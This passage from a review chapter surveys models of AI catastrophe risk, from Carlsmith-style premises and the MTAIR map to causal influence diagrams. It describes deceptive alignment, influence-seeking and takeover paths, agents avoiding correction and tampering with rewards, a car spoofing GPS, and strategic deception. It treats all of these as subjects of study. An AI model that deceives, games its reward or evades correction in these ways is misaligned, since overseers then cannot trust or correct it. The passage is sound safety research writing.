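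Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks distributions still assume too much, since analysts rarely have evidence for the shape they choose. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he argues that a probability mixes up randomness, such as how a die will land, with ignorance, such as what is printed on the die. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Judging from those three, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6.

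Lohn divides an expert's view into evidence for catastrophe (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to one. Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). A probability of 25% could come from an expert with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance, or from one with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and almost total ignorance. New evidence should hardly affect the first expert's view but could easily change the second's.

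Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a group of concerned experts gave 25%. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Lohn does not claim that they do, since nobody asked them. The two additional numbers would be most useful for Carlsmith's third premise, which he found much harder to think about than most. His 40% for it could rest on substantial evidence on both sides or on almost none.

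The formulas also have problems. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 0.32, higher than either expert's. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is 0.03 or 0.042, depending on which of two standard rules he uses for conflicting evidence. He acknowledges that such rules can give strange results. The formula for probability is also unreliable when all the evidence is on one side. It gives the first expert, with *C* = 0.15, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.85, a probability of 100%, which is surely not what someone who reports being 85% ignorant means.

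Lohn's practical advice, which doesn't depend on these formulas, is that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts would still be guessing, but policymakers could at least tell whether an estimate of 5% rests on strong evidence or on very little.

### A bowtie with borrowed numbers

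A preprint posted in June 2026 returns to ordinary probabilities and estimates the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie, a diagram with the harmful event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. The six threats on the left include recursive self-improvement, deceptive systems and the malicious use of AI. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it, and each barrier has a probability of failing. For deception, the starting probability is 0.20 and the barriers are training that makes systems accept correction, monitoring, and better alignment techniques:

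0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027.

The same calculation applies to the other threats, and the six results add up to about 12%. A simulation that varies every input within a range gives a median of 12.8%, with 90% of results between 11.3% and 14.4%.

The preprint says that this agrees with expert estimates, but the agreement is largely circular because most of the inputs come from those estimates. For example, it supports the 0.45 failure rate for alignment techniques partly with Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise. That 40% is the probability that one kind of system is much harder to build than another, given two earlier premises, not the rate at which a safeguard fails. The same row cites the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from unaligned AI, which is an estimate of the final outcome. For the threat that an AI resists shutdown, the preprint attributes a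 figure of about 65% to Carlsmith, but his two 65% figures in the six-premise argument concern feasibility and trillion-dollar damage. For many other values, the preprint lists "no direct quote" and states that it inferred the value from a general discussion.

The interval is also misleadingly narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high values mostly cancel out low ones. But if experts are too optimistic about one safeguard, they are probably too optimistic about others. The total is about 4% when every input on the left side is at the low end of its stated range, and about 30% when they are all at the high end.

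The structure also affects the result in ways that have little to do with AI. Malicious use has the lowest starting probability of the six threats, at 10%, but contributes more to the total than any threat except deception because it has only two barriers, while the others have three. Adding a third barrier that works half the time would halve its contribution.

On the right side of the bowtie, the preprint calculates an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. Its formula multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance that humans lose control, but the preprint presents the result as the severity if they do lose control, and takes it as a sign that emergency measures would mostly work. Dividing by 12.8% to remove that chance gives more than 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up the severities of six different consequences.

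## Mapping disagreement: the MTAIR model

Carlsmith's six premises help two people locate their disagreement only if both accept this way of dividing the argument. Some of his reviewers rejected it, and a short chain of premises can't represent that objection. Other researchers tried to map the whole debate, including the arguments about how to divide it. They built their maps around cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's conclusion. If two people expect human-level AI at very different dates, but neither would revise their estimate of the risk on learning the true date, the date is not a crux for them.

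### The 2019 diagram

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a diagram of fifteen questions that they considered important and controversial among alignment researchers. These include whether the first AI to match people at almost all economically relevant mental tasks will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal, and whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly. Arrows link the answers with other questions, failure scenarios and the kinds of research that each answer favours.

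Some researchers wanted to build systems and correct faults as they appeared. Others wanted something close to a mathematical proof of safety before anyone ran a powerful system. Cottier and Shah traced this dispute to underlying questions, such as whether a catastrophic failure would be almost impossible to recognise in advance. Correcting faults also requires time for trial and error, so it is a poor plan if AI abilities jump suddenly. Two people arguing about research methods might therefore discover that they disagree about the speed of progress.

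The arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", so nobody can calculate a probability from them. They are also hard to check. When a reader asked about one arrow a few months later, Cottier replied that he had not written down the reason for it and was no longer certain what it was. He had left out another possible arrow because the connection seemed too weak to justify the clutter.

Cottier and Shah also omitted premises that they thought their colleagues accepted, including the orthogonality thesis and the complexity of human values. This kept the diagram readable but limited it to disagreements among insiders. The following year, Garfinkel challenged the argument from complexity. Readers pointed out that the diagram also left out deliberate misuse and when advanced AI might arrive.

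### From a diagram to a model

Cottier and several others then built a much larger map in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR. They published it in parts in 2021 and collected the results in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do almost all the mental work people are paid for. Its six main modules cover:

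1. analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence;
2. the routes by which people might build HLMI, and when;
3. how fast AI improves afterwards, and whether one system gets far ahead;
4. whether training produces systems with goals of their own;
5. how much different kinds of safety research would help;
6. the ways it could all end in catastrophe.

Each module contains its own network of questions, and the module's results feed into later modules. The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing quantitative models. A user can enter a single probability for a question, or a distribution if they are unsure of the probability. The program simulates how often each outcome occurs. Users can replace one expert's estimates with another's, or with their own, and rerun the model.

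An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one question should change a person's estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, someone who thinks evolution produced human intelligence through a few small changes to the ape brain may expect AI to improve abruptly too, so an arrow can run from this analogy with evolution to the speed of AI progress. But changing that person's view of evolution would not slow AI progress. The map therefore cannot be used to compare interventions until someone separates the causal arrows from the rest. It also has no loops, so it leaves out the feedback in stories of gradual failure.

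### From a hidden goal to a takeover

*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (2021) describes the last part of the map in enough detail to follow a path through it. One such path starts with mesa-optimisation, in which an optimisation process produces another optimiser. Natural selection, for instance, favoured whatever helped people reproduce, but produced people who pursue pleasure even when that leaves them with fewer children.

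| Node | What happens on this path | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa-optimisation | Training produces a system with a goal of its own | Evidence that trained systems do not plan towards goals |
| Deceptive alignment | The system behaves well in training so that people will deploy it | Tests that reveal its real goal |
| Influence-seeking behaviour | It tries to gain resources and influence over people | Evidence that HLMI will not act like an agent |
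| Correct course as we go | People fail to notice or fix the problem in time | Slower progress, or systems that accept correction |
| Misaligned HLMI | Nobody gave the system safe goals in advance either | A method that works at the first attempt |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The leading project overpowers or outgrows everyone else | Governments, laws or rival AI systems that stop it |
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | The project uses its advantage and causes an existential catastrophe | Nothing further in the model |

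The last row does not include deterrence, which was a separate condition in ASI-PATH. MTAIR treats the catastrophe as certain once a project has the advantage and its interests are sufficiently opposed to humanity's.

Deceptive alignment affects the path in two places, because it makes the problem harder to notice and makes the system more likely to seek influence. Suppose the chance of deceptive alignment is 25%. If the system is deceptive, people fail to correct it 80% of the time and it seeks influence 90% of the time. If it is not, the figures are 20% and 30%. Overall, correction fails in 35% of cases and the system seeks influence in 45%. Multiplying these averages gives 16%, but the chance that both happen is higher:

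(0.25 × 0.80 × 0.90) + (0.75 × 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.225.

The map represents such shared causes. If better tests reduced the chance of deceptive alignment to 10%, a user could change that one number and the result would fall to about 13%. With a chain of separately estimated premises, the user would have to remember to change two estimates.

MTAIR also includes three possible catastrophes in which no single project gains a decisive advantage. In the first, which it calls "correlated automation failure", influence-seeking systems take control together once society depends on them, as in Christiano's "bang". The second resembles Christiano's "whimper". In the third, AI does what its owners want, but competition between them destroys most of what people value. Preventing one project from dominating the world would therefore block only one of MTAIR's four catastrophes, whereas it would block the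 only catastrophe in ASI-PATH.

For some nodes, the team had to replace a loose concept with a calculation. A "decisive strategic advantage" is hard to measure, so one module calculates when the leading project would produce more than half of the world's economic output. Suppose a project accounts for 0.1% of the economy when it develops HLMI, its output then doubles every month, and everyone else's stays constant. After ten months, its output has grown about a thousandfold and makes up just over half of the total, so a one-year lead would be enough. If its output doubled every year instead, the project would need a ten-year lead.

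This route assumes that the AI never attacks or manipulates anyone, so it gives a lower bound on the likelihood of a takeover. An AI that did might need far less than half of the economy to start with, because it could gain resources along the way, just as Napoleon built his Grande Armée while conquering Europe. A separate node covers that possibility, but it relies on a very uncertain judgement and has no comparable formula.

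*Modeling Failure Modes* acknowledges that the logic of these outcomes is more binary than the team thought justified. The model leaves out worlds with both safe and unsafe AI systems. It also leaves out worlds in which people lose control temporarily and then recover it, a possibility that matters a great deal in stories of gradual failure.

### How far the numbers got

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and use those to run the whole model. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021) explains why they did not do this first. Experts who mean different things by "HLMI" or "mesa-optimiser" will give estimates that should not be averaged. People who are not already worried about mesa-optimisers may not know the term, and if only those who are worried can answer, the estimates will be biased.

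The team therefore started with a method from anthropology called pile sorting. An expert sorts cards with terms from the debate into groups, adds any missing terms, and explains the arrangement. The interviewer can then see whether two experts organise the subject differently before asking either for a numerical estimate. The team had tried the method only on its own members, and had not found a clear way to summarise the results.

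The MTAIR team also wanted to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the model was badly structured. Including these would make the output better reflect the real uncertainty, but it would require estimating how wrong the model was likely to be, which is at least as hard as answering the original questions. The team acknowledged that the conceptual map might be more valuable than any numbers.

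The MTAIR software was run with numbers in a demonstration. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Valentin Meyer's 2025 thesis, reproduces a diagram from the demonstration in which Carlsmith's model supplies the detailed "inside view" of the risk. The worked example therefore came from an argument much simpler than MTAIR's own map of the debate. The 2022 report described the software as an "initial" implementation that could incorporate probabilities, but filling in the whole map with experts' estimates was still a plan.

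### Does finding the crux bring people together?

Showing people what they disagree about may not change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to do both. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute. FRI ran this one in April and May 2023, after AI experts and superforecasters had differed widely in an earlier forecasting tournament.

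The 22 participants formed a concerned group, all experts, and a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters. They spent many hours reading and debating, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. At the end, the concerned group put that chance at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

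One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Yet FRI expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups, or 5%.

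A question can matter to both sides and still do little to narrow their disagreement. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 percentage points, and both consider a question like the one above.

| | Worried expert | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
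| Risk if the answer is no | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

A yes would widen the gap, even though the sceptic's estimate would rise more than fivefold. Averaging over both answers, the worried expert should expect a gap of 17 points and the sceptic a gap of 11. Both expect some convergence, but only because they disagree about how likely a yes is. Each person's current estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If they gave a yes the same chance, they should expect the gap to stay the same on average. To find questions that would reduce disagreement, the modeller has to look for ones that the two sides would answer differently, as well as ones that matter most to everyone.

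The sides were closer on a longer timescale. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasised that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time. Timing is therefore probably part of the dispute, but it is unclear how large a part, because the long-term question also covered a wider range of harms than the question about 2100.

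*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), published in *Risk Analysis* with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration", reports a small study that cannot show whether the groups differed because of their views about AI or because experts and forecasters reason differently. The study also limited its near-term cruxes to questions that would be answered by 2030, so a later event might explain much more of the disagreement.

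Asking people the same questions may also fail to show why they disagree. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people often disagree because they divide the world up differently, and suggests entering one's own probabilities into another person's model. If the answer still seems wrong, the disagreement is probably about the model's structure. This test is easier with MTAIR than with a list of questions, provided the map includes the other person's way of dividing up the subject.

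### Conditional trees

FRI's other 2024 study looked for informative questions without trying to change anyone's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They arranged these events in a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network in which each event makes extinction more or less likely. As in MTAIR, the links did not have to be causal.

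The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how either answer would change their view of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much its answer should change a person's estimate on average. A question about an alarming but almost impossible event has a low value, as does one about a likely event that would change the estimate little.

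They expressed the results as a percentage of the maximum, which a question would reach only if its answer removed all uncertainty about extinction.

| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or assets, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| AI developers must disable or destroy a power-seeking system at high cost, by 2050 | 1.59% |
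| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

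Asking experts what would change their minds therefore seems to produce better questions than choosing popular ones. But even the best question would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty unresolved. Its warning would also come late, because AI would already have killed many people, which is close to the harm the question is supposed to predict. The question about rights and assets could give an earlier warning. Its answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

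The 6.34% is a share of each forecaster's own uncertainty, so it can't be compared with the 5%, which is a share of the gap between two groups. The ratings came mostly from sceptical forecasters, who spent no more than a minute on each question. Both groups cared about concrete harms, but the experts gave more weight to whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. This difference is tentative because the samples were small, but it suggests that a single list of warning signs will not be equally useful to both groups.

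People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues proposed checking this from 2030, when the earliest questions have answers. Until then, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting website, lets anyone make predictions about extinction and four of the most informative questions.

### The price of a large map

MTAIR covers far more of the debate than Carlsmith's six premises, and it can show links between questions that a chain of premises hides. But the number of judgements grows quickly. Carlsmith's argument requires six probabilities from each expert, while a map of fifty yes-or-no nodes, each with three others pointing to it, requires 400, which would take nearly seven hours at a minute each.

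Krys, who has run workshops to obtain estimates for AI risk models, reports that experts preferred narrow questions to broad ones. However, it is difficult to combine hundreds of answers without errors accumulating. McCaslin and colleagues avoided much of this work by linking each question directly to extinction. Each question needs three judgements, so 75 questions need 225, and the total grows only in proportion to the number of questions. But direct links do not show how the questions relate to one another. Two warning signs might both reveal the same dangerous ability, in which case seeing the second would add little, so the questions' values cannot simply be added up.

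A large map also goes out of date. In October 2021, a reader started rebuilding Cottier and Shah's diagram in software for belief networks, found several arrows missing, and asked whether anyone still used it. MTAIR had the same problem when it was new. *Modeling Failure Modes* referred readers to other work for a more current account of AI takeover than the team's model. A map of a fast-moving debate needs continual revision, but MTAIR's original funding lasted only a year.

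*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that uses language models to extract probabilistic models from written arguments. This could greatly reduce the work of drawing and updating maps. It would not settle what "HLMI" means or which arrows belong on the map, and in 2026 Jackson and colleagues still describe both the structure and the numbers of catastrophic AI scenarios as contested. A more manageable approach would be to use the large map as a checklist for finding what a short argument has left out, and to ask experts for numbers only where the answer could change a decision.

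## Causal influence diagrams of an AI agent's incentives

MTAIR's arrows do not necessarily stand for causes, so nobody can use the map to predict the effects of redesigning an AI system. From 2019, Tom Everitt and other researchers, many at DeepMind, built much smaller models with causal arrows. A typical one covers a single AI agent and its environment. A designer can use it to check whether a particular design could create incentives like the drives Omohundro had described in general terms.

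### Nodes, arrows and equations

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the method with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. A causal influence diagram is a graph without loops that contains three kinds of node:

- A decision node is something the agent chooses, here the recommended number of calories.
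- A utility node is something the agent tries to maximise, here the person's fitness.
- A chance node is any other variable, here the person's physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker.

Solid arrows represent causal effects. Physical activity affects the step count and fitness, and the calories also affect fitness. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it chooses. The system observes the step count but cannot measure physical activity, so only the step count has a dotted arrow to the decision.

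The diagram specifies only structure, so a modeller has to supply parameters to calculate how much fitness a recommendation adds. Some conclusions hold whatever the parameters are. For example, the system would gain nothing from an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, yields no result until someone fills in six probabilities.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) combined the diagrams with structural equations. Each chance or utility node has an equation that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it and a random term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it observes. The policy then serves as the missing equation, and the result is an ordinary causal model. To intervene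 on a variable, the modeller replaces its equation with a fixed value.

The equations also make it possible to work out what would have happened to the same person, with the same random terms, if the agent had chosen differently. The definition of an incentive relies on a counterfactual of this kind, and the probabilities for each node are generally not enough to work it out.

### The path test

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, asked when an agent would use its decision to control some variable *X* as a means of getting more utility. They call this an instrumental control incentive. Let *X*(*d*) be the value that *X* would take under some decision *d*, and let *U*(*X*(*d*)) be the utility if *X* took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

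E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*],

where E is the average given what the agent observes. In other words, the agent's influence on *X* makes a difference to its utility, apart from anything else the decision does.

For diagrams with one decision, a simple test shows whether such an incentive is possible. The graph must contain a directed path

decision → … → *X* → … → utility.

No choice of parameters can create the incentive unless a path leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. Without a path from the decision to *X*, the agent cannot change *X*, and without one from *X* to the utility, changing *X* gains the agent nothing. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the whole path exists, at least some parameters do create the incentive.

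The 2019 paper had used a broader test, based on whether an agent would benefit from setting a variable even if it had no means of doing so. Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. For example, a system that recommends posts might gain a lot if it could choose what its users believed before they first logged in, but its recommendations can't change those earlier beliefs.

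Designers can also ask which variables an optimal agent would respond to. In one of the 2021 examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects later grades, and that gender affects neither school nor grades. An accurate predictor therefore has an incentive to respond to race through the school, even though race is not one of its inputs, but no incentive to respond to gender. Withholding the name of the school removes the incentive to respond to race. In other cases designers want an agent to have an incentive to respond, such as to its shutdown button.

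### The recommender and its redrawn graph

A company wants a system to choose posts that users will click on, but it doesn't want the system to change users' opinions to get more clicks. In the diagram, posts affect a user's later opinions, and both affect clicks. The path posts → later opinions → clicks passes the test, so the system may have an incentive to shift opinions.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a user starts with moderate opinions. Neutral posts leave those opinions unchanged, while polarising posts make them extreme.

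| Click rate | Neutral posts | Polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| User with moderate opinions | 20% | 15% |
| User with extreme opinions | 10% | 40% |

Neutral posts get a click rate of 20%. Polarising posts get 40% because they make the user's opinions extreme, so the optimal policy is to show polarising posts. If the user saw polarising posts but held the opinions they would have had after neutral ones, the click rate would be 15%. This differs from 40%, so the definition is satisfied. Polarising posts would get fewer clicks than neutral ones if they didn't change the user's opinions.

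Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model makes the predictions from the user's original opinions. Posts still affect later opinions, but no path now leads from those opinions to the utility node. The system compares 20% with 15% and chooses neutral posts. The company gets half as many clicks, which may be difficult to accept if its competitors don't make the same change.

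Users' opinions can still change after the incentive is removed. If moderate users clicked on 25% of polarising posts instead of 15%, the redesigned system would choose polarising posts for that reason alone, and users would still end up with extreme opinions. This shift in opinion would not help the redesigned system meet its objective, as it does for the original system.

Whether the redesign works also depends on how the company trains the predictor. Suppose it uses old records of users who started out moderate and then saw polarising posts for weeks. Those users clicked 40% of the time, so the model predicts 40% for polarising posts and the system polarises users after all. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggested training on posts offered one at a time. But Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*,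 pointed out that the redrawn graph looks the same whether or not the company follows this advice. For each variable, they added a node representing how it depends on its causes. The larger graph includes a path missing from the smaller one, in which the way people react to posts can affect how the predictor works, which in turn affects the system's policy.

### Reward tampering

An agent that learns from rewards might find it easier to alter the rewards than to do its task. Writers had worried about this for years before *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) used the diagrams to work out which designs avoid it. The reward function is the rule, usually a computer program, that converts the state of the world into a reward. If the agent can change that program, the diagram contains a path from its action through the reward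 function to later rewards, as well as the intended path through the state of the world.

They illustrated the problem with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the program if the agent walks past, so the agent can avoid correction by taking another route. It can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. Whether it avoids the user or uses these squares depends on what it maximises.

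| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rewards from whatever program is running at the time | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Rewards as today's program would score them, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| The same rewards, but planning as if no later change would affect its behaviour | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
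| The rewards the user really intends, which it has to infer | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Rewards from the program the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent behaves as Omohundro predicted, protecting its present goal so that its future actions will serve it. The third has the same goal but doesn't protect it, because it plans as if its future self will keep pursuing that goal. Whether an agent protects its goal therefore depends partly on how designers set up its planning. The third agent has no reason to seek correction either. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would probably keep collecting rocks. It also has no reason to protect its program from accidental damage.

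These results require assumptions, which appear in the diagrams as missing arrows. One is that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The fourth agent has an incentive to learn what the user wants, and might interrogate the user by force. It could also ignore a genuine correction if its designers gave it a wrong theory of how corrections relate to the user's wishes.

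An agent can also deceive the reward program without altering it. Everitt and colleagues imagined a self-driving car that discovers a GPS bug, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Here the causal path runs from the action through the sensor reading to the reward. A possible remedy is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw reading. A car that knows the GPS is wrong would then get no reward for the false arrival. This works only if the reward program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

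### What counts as an agent

In all these examples the modeller decided in advance which node was the decision. Kenton and colleagues wanted to identify the decision node by experiment. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 75%, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right finds the cheese with probability

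(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. An experimenter who sees that the mouse adapts can mark its choice as a decision. By making many such changes and cutting some of the links between variables, the experimenter can also find out what the mouse is trying to obtain. Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure recovers the right graph, provided that the agents choose optimally and the experimenter can intervene on every part of the system.

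Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, an AI system that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. A system that changed its behaviour after reading about a change in its surroundings would seem to qualify as an agent without further training, at least for changes of that kind.

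*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure as arbitrary because it can find an agent in a model that has separate nodes for how each variable depends on its causes, but none in essentially the same model without those nodes. The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure of how much assuming that a system pursues a goal helps to predict its behaviour. This is probably closer to how people think about animals and machines, but a designer still needs a cut-off to choose between a square and a circle on a diagram.

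### Deception and several agents

Deception involves at least two parties, so a diagram of it needs decisions and utilities for each. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception for such diagrams in 2023. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and applies it to a war game. A signaller is strong with a probability of 90% and weak otherwise. It knows its strength and decides whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees only that decision and wants to attack weak signallers but not strong ones. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

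If the signaller always defends, the opponent does best to attack only those who retreat. The signaller then averages (0.9 × 3) + (0.1 × 2) = 2.9 points. An honest signaller, which retreats when weak and suffers an attack, averages 2.8. When a weak signaller defends, it meets all three conditions for deception:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2, so it defends only to prevent the attack.
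2. The opponent has a false belief. It acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen the truth.
3. The signaller does not hold that belief itself. It would act no differently on learning that it was weak, so its behaviour does not depend on being strong.

The definition depends only on how the two parties behave, or would behave in other circumstances, so researchers can apply it without deciding whether a machine has beliefs in the human sense. They do need to know how each party would behave in circumstances that may never occur, which is easy in a small game but hard for a large AI system.

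Sahbane and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one deletes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the opponent's while the signaller is training. The signaller then learns to be honest because it can no longer gain by misleading anyone, but it also cannot learn to inform or persuade. In a second game, the partner had to guess a number that only the signaller could see. The signaller could earn points only by influencing the guess, so with the arrow deleted it learned nothing. The other remedy checks each new policy for deception and keeps only those that pass. It produced the best honest policy in both games, but it required a safe policy to start from and a check of every possible situation. This was feasible because each game had only one round and a handful of situations.

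Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, gave a general account of diagrams with several agents. When agents respond to one another, the effect of an intervention depends on whether they know about it before they choose their policies. Suppose someone makes every signaller in the war game weak. If neither side finds out in time to adapt, signallers keep defending and opponents keep holding back. If both sides know in time, opponents attack whatever they see, and signallers retreat and get 1 point instead of 2. Similarly, an AI system may behave differently in a safety test it knows about in advance than in one it doesn't expect.

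A game can also have several Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask whether an intervention would help in every equilibrium or only in some. Their method represents the mutual dependence of policies as a loop, which ordinary diagrams cannot contain. The survey *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) leaves out counterfactual questions about games because "their practical utility is under scrutiny".

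### From the diagram to a trained system

The path test concerns optimal policies, which a trained system may not have. A recommender that has tried polarising posts for only a day at a time may never discover that they raise its utility after a month. Training might also give a system a goal other than the one at the utility node, as on the mesa-optimisation path in MTAIR. The designers would then take reassurance from a diagram with predicted clicks as the utility, while the system pursued something else. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues set aside both this mismatch between goals and the problem of choosing the right reward.

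The same paper states that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot confirm one. An arrow means that one variable may affect another, but the effect could be zero. A path also does not show how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains 25 percentage points in clicks by shifting opinions has the same diagram as one that gains a hundredth of a point. The method is therefore best suited to comparing designs and finding paths that designers want to remove.

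The analysis also requires a correct causal graph. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for AI than elsewhere, since many causal relationships follow from the designers' own choices. This holds for the arrow from a reward program to a reward, but much less for the arrow from posts to opinions, which depends on how people behave.

Recent work has partly automated the drawing of influence diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that turns a causal graph into an influence diagram. The algorithm adds a value node for each variable that contributes value of its own, and draws arrows to that node from the variable and its direct effects. The modeller still has to supply the causal graph and say what is valuable. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has agents based on language models draw a diagram of their own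 task, consult it before acting and revise it as they learn more. People can inspect the diagram, which is an advantage over an unexplained decision. But if the agent overlooks a harmful side effect, its diagram will probably omit it too.

Other researchers have extended the theory. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) develops a related framework that also draws on economics. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, and concludes that this is impossible. If this holds for real systems, developers could not rely on asking an AI whether it has found a way to tamper with its rewards.

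### Could any simple model show a risk of extinction?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a model would have to contain to help evaluate the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument they considered has four premises: people cannot specify their values perfectly, an imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, enough disruption kills everyone, and restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful agent.

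They compared the task to judging whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model without a moving Moon cannot help, however elegant it is. By the same reasoning, they derived five conditions that any informative model of the extinction argument must meet:

1. The modeller has at least tried to represent the real world accurately.
2. The things people care about, such as happiness or harm, are not basic elements of the model. A model in which the agent chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" fails.
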